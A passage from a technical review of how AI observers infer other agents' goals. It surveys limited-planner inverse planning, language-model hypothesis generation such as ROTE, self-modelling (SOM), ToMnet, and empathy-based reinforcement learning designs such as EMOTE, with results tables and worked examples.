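| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
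| Gem maze (3) | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block words (5) | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Server attacks (20) | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

The limited planner easily beat ordinary Bayesian IRL in the three large worlds, where Bayesian IRL often did no better than guessing. In the small taxi world, ordinary Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate. Plan recognition was the most accurate method on every task at this stage, but took between 3 and 12 times as long as the limited planner.

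These accuracy figures are less favourable to the limited planner than they look, because the actors were also limited planners, with the same settings the observer assumed. Even so, the Bayesian observer that knew which states to value was more accurate on three of the four tasks. Its Boltzmann model of the actor was wrong, but usually good enough to identify the goal. The limited planner's main advantage in these tests was therefore that it needed less computation, rather than that it modelled the actor more accurately.

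The times allow only a rough comparison, since the Bayesian methods ran in a different programming language on a faster computer. The averages also don't show when the computation happens. On the server task, the limited planner needed 400 seconds before its first update, but only about 4 seconds for each action after that. Plan recognition needed about 330 seconds for every action.

In a pilot study, participants watched ten paths through the gem maze, six of them clearly inefficient or failed, and rated the possible goals every six steps. (The main text reports eight participants and the supplement five.) The limited planner's probabilities correlated with the average human ratings at 0.89, against 0.51 for the Bayesian observer that was given the states to value. On a path where the actor fetched one key, went the wrong way and turned back for another, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80.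 When the actor turned back, the human ratings and the limited planner's probabilities shifted. The Bayesian observer's probabilities shifted much more slowly, because it assumes a Boltzmann actor, which might well undo a step by accident.

Part of this gap may come from how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set up the Bayesian observer. The actor it imagines receives a reward only at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the difference between a good step and a bad one shrinks with distance. If the reward is 1 and the goal is 20 steps away, a step forward is worth 0.135 and a step back 0.109. With α = 1, as in the accuracy tests, the actor is less than 3% more likely to step forward than back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised α to 5 for the comparison with people, but they attribute the Bayesian observer's early preference for the red gem to the remaining effect of distance. The maze models of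 Baker and colleagues penalize each step instead, so the evidence from a step doesn't weaken with distance, and the models' inferences closely matched people's despite using Boltzmann policies. A Bayesian observer of that kind might have done better on the inefficient paths, though it would still have failed once a goal became unreachable.

Inference with the limited planner also worked fairly well on real people's plans. Five people solved problems in the gem maze and the block task. After three quarters of their actions, the observer ranked their true goals first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in the block task.

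### Where the saving comes from

All the methods in the comparison had the same short list of goals and the same complete model of the world, so these advantages can't explain why the limited planner was faster than the others. They may explain why any of them was fast enough to use.

In the gem maze, the limited planner needs less computation than Bayesian IRL mostly because it searches towards particular goals, which plan recognition also does. Bayesian IRL updated 250,000 states and still didn't find usable values, while plan recognition examined about 6,150 states and the limited planner about 2,100. Searching for particular goals instead of solving the whole MDP thus reduced the number of states by a factor of at least 40. The human-like part of the method, short searches and reused plans, reduced it by a further factor of about 3. Across the four tasks, the limited planner examined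 between a half and a sixth as many states as plan recognition.

Directed search requires a list of definite goals, so that the observer can estimate the distance to each, and a model of what every action does, so that it can search towards them. In the block task, accuracy fell from 77% to 33% when the observer replaced a good heuristic for estimating distance with a simple count of the conditions the actor had yet to meet, while the actor kept using the good heuristic. A general reward function, such as one that trades off speed, comfort and safety, may offer no measure of distance.

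The computation also grows with the number of goals on the list, because the observer keeps ten hypotheses for each goal, or 200 for 20 goals. The reward in the patrol task had six weights, and allowing ten possible values for each would give a million candidate rewards and ten million hypotheses. At 38 states per search, planning once for each hypothesis would mean examining 380 million states. The method can in principle handle numerical rewards, but the experiments tested only lists of 3 to 20 goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the finite list as an important limitation, since people can pursue an unlimited variety of goals.

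The method is therefore a counterexample, though a narrow one, to the idea that human-like inference must be slower. In large worlds with a few known goals, imagining a limited planner takes less computation than imagining a perfect one. Plan recognition is somewhat more accurate on ordinary behaviour, but imagining a limited planner improves accuracy on failed plans. The speed and accuracy results came from a version of the observer without rejuvenation, while the demonstrations with failed plans and the best agreement with people needed rejuvenation, so no single version produced all of the reported advantages.

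### Language models that write the hypotheses

Researchers still had to supply the goals, the rules of the world and the heuristic by hand. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published AutoToM, which has a language model propose hypotheses about the actor's beliefs, goals and desires, and then applies inverse planning to them. The observer no longer needs a fixed list of goals and can in principle consider any goal the language model can describe. However, the observer has to run the language model again for each new prediction.

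Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, modelled behaviour without representing goals. They started from the idea that people often don't think about each other's minds at all. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing doesn't need to know where the person is going, because people on crossings follow a familiar script. Their method, ROTE, represents such a script as a behavioural program, a short piece of Python that chooses the actor's next action from what the actor observes. One program might make the actor walk left until it meets a wall, then right until it meets another.

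ROTE shows a language model the actor's recent behaviour and asks for 30 programs that would explain it. It then applies Bayes' rule to the programs:

P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, program)

Here oᵢ is what the actor observed before action aᵢ. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. The action a program predicts has probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally. With six actions and ε = 0.1, predicting an action correctly makes a program 45 times as probable relative to one that predicted it incorrectly. ROTE discards programs that predict almost nothing correctly and requests replacements. It then predicts the next action by weighting each remaining program's prediction by that program's probability.

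Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, where ten hand-written scripts ranged from patrolling the walls to carrying green blocks to a corner. Given 20 steps of a script, ROTE predicted the next ten actions with 52% accuracy. A language model that predicted the actions directly reached 34%, and AutoToM reached 20%. Random guessing among the six actions would give 17%. When people acted out the same scripts, ROTE's accuracy fell to about 30%, compared with 18% for direct prediction and 16% for AutoToM. In a household simulator, where the task was to predict which of 19 tools a robot would use next, accuracy was 54% for ROTE, 33% for direct prediction and 5% for AutoToM.

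AutoToM's scores are weak evidence about inverse planning. The tests used small language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters, and with two of the three models AutoToM scored zero in every setting. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that those models failed to produce any usable hypotheses. A larger model might give a quite different result.

ROTE took longer than direct prediction to produce a single action because it first has to write and check its programs. It can then rerun them with almost no extra computation, while the other language-model methods have to generate new text for each step, so its total time rises much more slowly as the number of predictions grows. The programs could also be reused in a new layout without refitting. ROTE was less accurate there than in the original layout, but still more accurate than the alternatives.

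Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the next five actions, and report that ROTE matched human accuracy. The difference between ROTE and people on the hand-written scripts was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, this doesn't show that they were equally accurate. People had also seen three earlier examples of each actor's behaviour, while ROTE had seen none. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, and people were better when the actor had an aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

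Behavioural programs are also intuitive because people can read them, but a readable explanation may be wrong. In one case, the language model described an actor as exploring at random when it was following a patrol route. Even a correct program predicts what the actor will do without identifying what the actor wants. If a person following a routine finds a door locked, ROTE might predict that they will keep trying the handle, but without an estimate of their goal, it can't work out another way to help.

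## Asking what one's own goal would have been

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to specify how an imagined actor plans, and ROTE has to write new programs for each actor. An observer that can do the actor's task can instead use its own policy as a model of the actor. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), puts the observer in the actor's position and searches for the goal that would have led the observer to act as the actor did.

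The idea comes from a debate about how people infer what others think and want. One view is that people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Robert Gordon in 1986, and Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman in 1998, proposed that people also simulate others, by imagining themselves in the other person's place and using their own decision-making to work out what they would do. Gallese and Goldman linked this ability to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

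A simulator can use its own way of choosing in place of a theory of how people choose, so it may misread anyone who chooses differently. Raileanu and colleagues call the approach a first approximation.

### One step of the coin game

A SOM observer is also a player. It shares a game with the actor, both can see the whole board, and each player's reward depends on both players' goals. The players can't communicate, so each has to infer the other's goal. A neural network f gives the probability of each action:

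P(observer's action) = f(observer's state, observer's goal, guess at actor's goal)

To model the actor, the observer uses the same network with the same weights, but swaps the inputs:

P(actor's action) = f(actor's state, guess at actor's goal, observer's goal)

In the coin game, the players take turns moving on an 8 × 8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each player has a colour as its goal. If the two players together collect n₁ coins of the first player's colour, n₂ of the second's and n₃ of the remaining colour, both receive

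R = n₁² + n₂² − n₃²

Suppose the observer's colour is orange, the actor's is cyan, and the remaining colour is red. The observer starts with a weight of 0.33 on each colour. The actor then steps up, towards a cyan coin. In the actor's position, the observer's network would step up with probability 0.7 if its goal were cyan, 0.2 if it were orange and 0.1 if it were red. If the network's response to a mixed guess is the average of these, it gives the actor's step a probability of 0.33.

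The observer now computes how this probability changes with the guess and shifts the guess to raise it. The network's weights stay fixed until the end of the game. At Raileanu and colleagues' learning rate, ten of these updates raise the weight on cyan to 0.46 and lower orange to 0.28 and red to 0.26. (The real method also adds random noise to the guess, which helps it compute slopes for a discrete choice.) The observer then takes its own turn as if the actor's goal were certainly cyan, but keeps all three weights in its guess for the next update.

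Bayes' rule would have raised the probability of cyan to 0.70. In SOM, how much a single action counts depends on the number of updates. One update would raise the weight on cyan only to 0.35, but with more and more updates the weight would approach 1, because no other goal makes the step as probable.

Swapping the inputs also introduces an error, because the observer enters its own goal where the actor's guess at that goal should go. The simulated actor therefore starts out knowing the observer's goal, which the real actor still has to infer.

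Raileanu and colleagues contrast SOM with IRL, which they describe as estimating an actor's reward function from behaviour collected offline and then training a separate policy to maximise that reward. SOM infers the goal during the game and doesn't need a second policy. The contrast is fair for batch methods such as Abbeel and Ng's, but Li and Burdick's online observer doesn't need offline data either. SOM also solves an easier problem, because the observer only chooses from a short list of goals.

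### Three games

Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three other kinds of player. One had no model of the other player, one had a network that also predicted the other player's next action, and one used a separate network for that prediction. A fourth kind knew the other player's true goal, which showed how much perfect inference would help.

In the coin game, SOM earned more than each of the three alternatives. The best strategy is to collect equal numbers of both players' colours and none of the third. SOM players collected significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour, though still fewer than of their own. The alternatives collected their partner's colour and the third colour equally often, even though two of them predicted the partner's actions correctly about half the time. Predicting the partner's next move was therefore not enough for these two to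 work out which coins to collect.

In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three particular items, and there are too few for both to finish. SOM won about 75–80% of games against each alternative, and the alternatives won about 15–20%. The player with a separate prediction network only tied with the player that had no model of its opponent. SOM lost by a wide margin to the player that knew its opponent's goal.

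In the door game, one player must stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. SOM did better than the alternatives on average, but by a smaller margin. The observer can simulate a partner only after it has learned both roles, and it generally needs more steps to identify the goal.

Across the games, SOM identified the other player's goal in about 60–80% of episodes, counting a guess as correct only if it stayed correct until the end. Guessing at random from all the possible goals would be right a third of the time in the coin game, a quarter in the recipe game and a fifth in the door game. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of SOM's correct identifications came within the first five steps, so it found the goal that early in a little over half of all episodes.

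The actors in these tests were networks that had learned the same game as the observer, mostly with the same architecture, so the observer's own policy was likely to be a good model of them. Raileanu and colleagues leave unfamiliar partners, and players unlike the observer, to future work. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether SOM's inferences resemble people's or are easy for people to follow.

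### What repeated updates cost

SOM needs almost no extra memory, because it adds no parameters to the observer's policy and its guess consists of one number per goal. It does need more computation. With ten updates, the observer runs the network forwards and backwards ten times for every action it sees, plus once forwards to choose its own action. Raileanu and colleagues say this makes SOM slower to train than the alternatives, but they don't report by how much.

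Most of the benefit comes from the first few updates. In the coin game, increasing the number of updates per step from one to five improved performance by 6.9%, while increasing it from ten to twenty improved performance by less than 0.45%. An observer short of time could therefore use five updates instead of the usual ten, as Raileanu and colleagues did in the recipe game.

These results don't show that SOM is slower than IRL, because SOM was compared only with other ways of modelling an opponent. An IRL observer that solves an MDP after each action might well need more computation than ten passes through a small network. The network has to learn to play first, and in the coin game, SOM players began to favour their partner's colour only after about two million training epochs. But an observer that is going to play needs a policy anyway, so some of this training would be necessary even without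 inference.

With so few goals, the observer might not need repeated optimisation. It could run the network once for each goal and apply Bayes' rule, which would take three to five forward passes and no backward ones. Optimisation would be more useful if there were too many goals to list, but none of the three games tests this.

### Training on many actors, then inferring in one pass

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, designed an observer that does no optimisation while it watches. They wanted fast inference because the observer has to work online, and they considered classical IRL too costly. Their network, ToMnet, learns from many actors in advance how behaviour reveals character. When it meets a new actor, it computes

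character = Σ f(past episode)

mental state = g(current episode so far, character)

prediction = h(current state, character, mental state)

Here f, g and h are neural networks, the sum runs over the past episodes, and "character" and "mental state" are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns. The trained weights capture what actors have in common, much like a Bayesian prior, and the two lists capture what is particular to the actor being observed. Spreading the work of inference over earlier training like this is called amortised inference.

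In one experiment, the actors were optimal planners in 11 × 11 mazes with four objects, and each actor strongly preferred one object. After seeing a single past episode, ToMnet predicted the actor's next move and the object it would take in a new maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues then penalized a fifth of the actors for every move, so they usually went for the nearest object. If an actor had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere. If the actor had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet usually predicted that it would take whatever was closest. ToMnet was distinguishing preferences from movement penalties, as an IRL observer would, but without having to produce a reward function.

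Other actors were neural networks with different fields of view, some with memory and some without. For new actors, the geometric mean of the probability ToMnet gave to the true next action was 48% with its character and mental-state networks and 33% with neither.

ToMnet could also predict the behavior of an actor that had a false belief about the world. Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for a toy that someone moved while she was away. In their version, an actor saw its preferred object, walked off to complete a subgoal, and sometimes did not see the object swap places with another. ToMnet, which had a full view of the scene, correctly predicted that the actor would still head for the old location. SOM, as Raileanu and colleagues describe it, cannot represent such a mistake because it assumes that both players see the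 whole board.

ToMnet infers quickly only because it has already been trained extensively. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 neural-network actors for it to observe and kept the best 20 of every 33. In all but the simplest experiment, ToMnet then trained on two million batches of 16 examples, the 32 million that Jara-Ettinger contrasted with an infant's experience. That much training makes sense if the observer will meet many similar actors, but not if it only needs to understand one person. Rabinowitz and colleagues didn't run an IRL method for comparison, so their experiments don't show how much time ToMnet's single pass saves.

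### Actors unlike those in training

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that SOM and its successors assume a fixed list of goals, which many environments don't provide. They also criticise ToMnet and related methods for needing to see the other agents' full behaviour while in use.

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the list of goals but replaces both the self-model and the repeated optimisation. Its observer trains a separate network on how the other players act when pursuing each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about their goals after every action. It also remembers which goals a player pursued in earlier episodes, giving more weight to recent episodes. This observer can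 learn about players who behave unlike itself, but it has to train a second network, which SOM does not.

A self-model may still work for agents whose skill differs somewhat from the observer's. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022), a robot learned to interpret others from its own behaviour, then watched agents that took up to four times as long to find their targets. Learning to attribute beliefs improved its predictions about as much for these agents as for agents like itself. The experiment varied how well the agents searched, which is a milder difference than having goals the observer has never had.

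ToMnet's main weakness is generalisation. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested an extended version, ToMnet-G, on animations based on infant studies. The observer watched a character's usual behaviour, then rated a pair of actions, and was correct if it rated the out-of-character action as more surprising than the expected one. When ToMnet-G had trained on every type of trial, it ranked 90% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for individual people and 96% for an inverse-planning model. When it had trained on every type except the one being tested, it fell to 65%, while the inverse-planning model stayed at 94%. In one such test, where the surprising character passed through a wall, ToMnet-G ranked only 5% of pairs correctly. The inverse-planning model had a built-in physics simulator, so it didn't have to learn that walls are solid.

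Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin built a variant of ToMnet, described in their paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). They concluded that it passes false-belief tests mostly by recognising patterns, since about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. That explanation fits the original ToMnet less well, because Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version on mazes where objects never changed places, and its predictions followed the same pattern.

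Fast guesses can still be useful if a planner checks them, a compromise that Jara-Ettinger had suggested. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, using a game where Alice tries to put two blocks together and Bob either helps or hinders her. Neither knows the other's goal, so an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice wants. There are 90 combinations of their goals. A neural network proposed a few of Alice's possible goals, and the observer used planning to weigh them. With only 6 hypotheses, the observer was about as accurate as one that considered all 90, even though the network's accuracy at inferring Alice's goal was about 17%. The observer was much less accurate when the proposals were random, and ToMnet on its own also did poorly.

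## Judging another's rewards by one's own

Self Other-Modeling (SOM) can recognise only goals that the observer has itself learned to pursue. A line of designs that began in 2019 uses something more general, the observer's own estimates of how good or bad each situation is. An observer that has learned to avoid falls can guess that a fall would be bad for someone else without seeing anyone fall. The designers call this empathy. It can greatly reduce the amount of observation needed, but only if the actor's values resemble the observer's.

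### A robot in the cat's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, wanted to stop robots from doing harm that their designers forgot to forbid, such as vacuuming the cat while cleaning a room. Their method, Empathic DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values from experience. The observer learns its own Q-values in the usual way. After each step, it also constructs a version of the new state in which it and the actor have changed places, and works out what that state would be worth to itself. A second network, which chooses the observer's actions, learns from a weighted target:

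target = β ( r + γ max Q(s′, a) ) + (1 − β) γ max Q(swapped s′, a)

Here r is the observer's own reward for the step, s′ is the new state, and β is the observer's selfishness. The method is ordinary DQN when β = 1, and the observer pursues only what it believes is good for the actor when β = 0.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step and discounts the future by 0.9. A step towards the cat leads to a state worth 10 to the robot, but it would be worth only 2 if the robot were in the cat's position. A step away leads to a state worth 8 from either position. A selfish robot scores the two steps at 10 and 8.2 and moves towards the cat. At β = 0.5 the scores are 5.9 and 7.7, so the robot moves away.

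Bussmann and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a robot and a cat could harm each other by colliding. The robot earned 1 for every step it survived, up to 500. If the cat harmed the robot, the episode ended, and if the robot harmed the cat, the cat disappeared. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they also learned to survive more slowly. A selfish robot could remove the only danger by harming the cat, whereas an empathic one had to learn to survive with the cat still there, which it eventually did. The inference didn't cause the delay, since it takes only one more evaluation of the network.

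In a second test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth 0.1 less than the collector's previous one. They shared the batteries most equally when the robot weighted its own interests and the human's equally.

Empathic DQN isn't a form of IRL, because the observer learns nothing about the actor's values from the actor's choices. The tests couldn't have shown whether its guesses were right, since the cat and the human both moved at random and had no preferences to compare them with. Hand-written code also produced the swapped states, using the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat.

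### Inferring the reward before mixing it in

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that swapping places gives the actor the observer's own goals. Their Sympathy framework infers the actor's reward from its behaviour instead, with an earlier IRL method called cascaded supervised learning. A neural network first learns to predict the actor's actions, and the observer treats the network's score for each action as a Q-value. It then rearranges the Bellman equation to recover a reward for each step:

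R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, b)

Finally, the method fits these rewards using one weight for each of five features, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. It suits online use because it learns from single steps without solving the MDP.

Potential shaping leaves the inferred rewards ambiguous. For example, adding 100 to every score in one state changes the inferred rewards but not the predicted actions. The inferred rewards may also be on a different scale from the observer's own, but the observer will add the two together. The framework therefore multiplies the inferred weights by a constant so that their absolute values have the same total as those of the observer's weights.

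The observer then learns from a mixture, β × (own reward) + (1 − β) × (rescaled inferred reward). Unlike in Empathic DQN, β changes with the situation. It rises towards 1 when the next state is much better for the actor than for the observer, and falls towards 0 when it is much worse. In a small Pac-Man maze, with the observer as Pac-Man and the actor as a ghost, β averaged 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for moves that got Pac-Man killed. The observer harmed the ghost less often than a selfish player did, and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn.

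The inferred rewards were less convincing. Rescaling sets the total but not how it is divided among the features. The ghost chased Pac-Man 80% of the time, yet in that maze the framework inferred that its reward was only +28 for killing Pac-Man and −257 for taking a step.

In two grid worlds, the actor needed the observer to open a door so that it could reach its pellets. The inferred weight for the door was +10.8 in one layout and −2.3 in the other, while the weight for the actor's own pellets was 1.2 and 3.2. In the first layout, the framework had mistaken a means for the main goal. (The two door weights aren't strictly comparable, because the first layout counted only the moment of opening and the second counted every step with the door open.)

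### Redrawing the scene

*Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022), a summary of doctoral research, calls this framework sympathetic because it only identifies the actor's goals. An empathetic framework would also map those goals back onto the observer. Senadeera hoped this would give a "faster and deeper understanding of the other", since the observer could use itself as a source of information.

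The resulting design is EMOTE (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023). The paper's example is a person who loves chocolate, dislikes liquorice, and sees someone enjoying liquorice. The observer can't share the enjoyment directly, but can understand it by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

EMOTE does this with two networks. The Imagination Network takes the scene as the actor sees it and redraws it. The redrawn scene then goes into a copy of the observer's own Q-network. Training changes only the Imagination Network, and aims for a scene in which the observer would do what the actor did. The loss has two parts:

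loss = (1 − δ) × [ −log P(actor's action | redrawn scene) ] + δ × | scene − redrawn scene |

P comes from applying a Boltzmann policy to the observer's Q-values. The first part penalises redrawn scenes in which the observer would act differently from the actor. The second part penalises every change to the scene, so that walls and floors stay as they are. The setting δ, between 0 and 1, determines the balance between the two parts.

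For example, the observer wants green pellets and the actor wants red ones. A red pellet is to the actor's left and a green one is below the actor, and the actor moves left. In the actor's position, the observer would value moving down at 8 and moving left at 2, so it would move left with probability 0.0025, and the first part of the loss is 6.0. If the Imagination Network swaps the two colours, the observer would almost certainly move left, and the first part falls nearly to 0. Suppose each recoloured pellet adds 1 to the second part. At δ = 0.2, the swapped scene has a total loss of 0.4, which is lower than the original scene's 4.8. It is also lower than the 0.75 from turning only the red pellet green, which would leave the observer undecided between two green pellets.

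At δ = 0.9, leaving the scene alone would have the lowest loss, 0.6, and the observer would conclude that the actor likes green. A high δ therefore brings back Empathic DQN's assumption that the actor wants what the observer wants. But Senadeera and colleagues found that fairly high values worked best, because they helped the network reproduce the walls and floors. Training was also hard to stabilise because the two parts of the loss can't both reach zero.

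### What borrowed values settle

After the Imagination Network redraws the scene, the observer treats its own Q-values for the redrawn scene as the actor's and applies the same rearranged Bellman equation as the Sympathy framework. It can no longer add 100 to every Q-value in a state, because the Q-values come from rewards it has received. If a green pellet is worth 10 to the observer, a red pellet should be worth about 10 to the actor, so the observer can add the two rewards without rescaling them.

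The later version of *EMOTE*, a 2024 conference paper by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, goes further and says that the method infers a unique reward function. Each set of Q-values does give exactly one reward function, but the Q-values depend on the redrawn scene, and several redrawn scenes may lead the observer to the same action. The penalty on changes selects among these scenes, much as Ng and Russell's preference for sparse rewards selected among candidate reward functions. In the experiments, two variants of EMOTE, one that redraws the scene cell by cell and one that redraws it as a whole, inferred rewards of different sizes for the actor's pellets.

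The scale of the inferred rewards also comes from the observer, so it gives no information about the actor. EMOTE would infer much the same rewards for an actor that values a pellet at 100 and a step at −10 as for one that values them at 10 and −1. Using the observer's scale is convenient for a robot that has to weigh two sets of interests, but it means assuming that the actor cares as strongly about its goals as the robot does about its own.

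Like the Sympathy framework, EMOTE works online, modelling the actor while the observer is still learning its own task. But it needs a separate Imagination Network for each actor, and its estimates settle only after the observer's Q-values do.

### A picture that a person can check

The redrawn scene is still a picture of the grid, so a person can compare it with the original to see what the observer has concluded. In the experiments, the actor's pellets usually took on the colour of the observer's, and the observer's pellets turned into floor, which suggests that the observer had found the right analogy. In two games, a button temporarily gave the observer the power to harm the actor. The redrawn scenes tended to reverse the button's status, so the observer was in effect using its own behaviour when in danger to understand an actor in danger. In the first game, on a scale where 1 means on,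 the average redrawn status was 0.76 when the button was originally off and the observer was in danger, and 0.24 when it was originally on and the actor was in danger.

The pictures can also expose mistakes. In one game, the actor needed the observer to press a button that opened a door, and the Imagination Network sometimes redrew the button as one of the observer's pellets. Senadeera and colleagues consider this reasonable because the actor moved towards the door, and the button was in front of it. However, the actor couldn't use the button and wanted only the pellets. A person could spot that the observer had confused the button with the pellets much more easily from the picture than from a list of Q-values. The evidence that people can interpret the pictures is Senadeera and colleagues' own reading of them, since they didn't ask anyone else to try.

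### EMOTE against the Sympathy framework

Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE inside the Sympathy framework, where it replaced the network that models the actor. In the two door games, the observer could help the actor by opening a door, but doing so reduced the observer's own reward by 1. In the two harm games, the observer earned points for harming the actor, and a considerate observer would refrain. The last column shows a hand-written rule that swaps the pellets' colours and hides the button.

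| Share of games in which the observer | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by cell | EMOTE, whole scene | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door, game 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Opened the door, game 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Harmed the actor, game 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Won, game 3 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Harmed the actor, game 4 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
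| Won, game 4 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE was clearly more considerate than the original framework in the second and third games and about equal in the fourth. In the first, one EMOTE variant matched the original framework and the other did worse. The margins of error are as large as 0.15, so small differences mean little. The 2024 version also compared EMOTE with three IRL methods in a game with two actors. A selfish observer took about 4.0 of the actors' pellets per game, EMOTE took 2.8 or 3.1 depending on the variant, and the two best IRL methods took 3.2. EMOTE's lead over those two is within the margin of error.

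The two methods differed more in the rewards they inferred. The original framework gave the actor a strongly positive reward for the button press in the first game and a slightly negative one in the second, even though the actor wanted pellets in both. EMOTE inferred similar rewards in both games, positive for the actor's pellets and close to the observer's own −1 for each step. In the third game, EMOTE also inferred that the actor strongly disliked being harmed, which the original framework missed.

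However, Senadeera and colleagues judged the estimates partly by how closely they resembled the observer's own rewards, which favors a method that uses those rewards to make its estimates. This test is fair in these games, where both agents mostly chase pellets and avoid harm, but it can't show how well EMOTE would do with an actor with different values.

Senadeera and colleagues write that the method "does not aim to outperform current state-of-the-art" and is meant to give robust, stable estimates that people can interpret. They assessed it on performance, inferred rewards and explainability, so the experiments don't show whether empathy made inference faster, as Senadeera had hoped in 2022. They don't present slower inference as an acceptable trade-off for a more human-like method in either version of the paper.

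### Actors that differ from the observer

The main objection to all of these designs, which Bussmann and colleagues anticipated, is that other agents may not be like oneself. They noted that a robot may receive a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat would not. They expected only some values to carry over, such as the badness of physical harm, and proposed using the observer's own values as a first guess about an unfamiliar kind of actor. IRL could then correct the guess, and the actor could signal when empathy had failed. Their experiments included neither correction.

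EMOTE allows the actor to want different things from the observer, as long as each corresponds to something the observer wants. Senadeera and colleagues describe two cases where this fails. If the actor's goals are more complex than the observer's, the actor will look simpler than it is, because the observer has nothing to map the extra goals onto. And if the observer's goal is to collect items but the actor's is to explore, there may be no useful analogy between them. A cleaning robot would face both problems when inferring the goals of the person whose home it cleans.

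In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested what happens when values differ in strength. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same predictor to what it sees happen to the others. Like Empathic DQN, this method judges the other agents' situations rather than inferring anything from their choices, so it still works when they choose badly. The agents then learn from their own reward plus a term that depends on how well the others seem to be doing.

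In one game with five agents, at least three have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to each agent standing at it. The best possible total is therefore 17. Selfish learners scored nothing, because pulling the lever only helps others. The best agents with borrowed values reached 17, as did agents that could see each other's true rewards. These two kinds of agents also had similar totals in a second game, where they had to clean a river so that apples would grow. In a third, where they had to leave apples uneaten so that more would grow, the agents that could see true rewards scored higher.

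Mohamed and colleagues then made an apple worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in the river game. The agents could no longer recover each other's true rewards, yet their total return stayed similar to that of agents with access to the true rewards, and the division was more even. This supports judging others' rewards by one's own less than it seems to, because even the agents that could see the true rewards didn't give more apples to those who valued them more, so wrong estimates could do little harm. All the agents also still valued apples. For agents whose rewards come from different events, Mohamed and colleagues suggest, as Bussmann and colleagues had, starting from one's own values and correcting them with IRL.

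Two other 2026 designs use the observer's own structure to model the other agent and infer the rest. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) addresses the prior problem of how an observer can tell that something is an actor at all. The observer starts with copies of the networks of an agent trained on some other task. It predicts how the scene will change, assuming that an agent of this kind is acting in it, and adjusts the networks to fit what it sees, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Things that move without a purpose should be hard to predict in this way.

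In Kuhn and colleagues' test on a 15 × 15 grid, the original agent had learned to collect food, while the actor had learned to reach the lower-left edge. A decoy wandered at random. The observer saw only the changing grid, without labels for the actor or its actions. After 35 episodes, it imitated the actor far better than a random walk would and performed nearly as well as the actor itself, so it must have learned mostly from the actor rather than the decoy. Kuhn and colleagues haven't yet tested the main question here, which is how performance falls as the actor becomes less like the original agent.

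*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting what others will do from caring how they fare, both of which are often called "empathy". It uses active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions based on the outcomes they expect and what they expect to learn. The observer assumes that its partner has the same kind of model as itself but may differ in how cooperative, responsive, consistent and caring it is, and infers these four quantities from the partner's moves. The designers separately set a weight, λ, for how much the partner's payoff counts in the observer's decisions.

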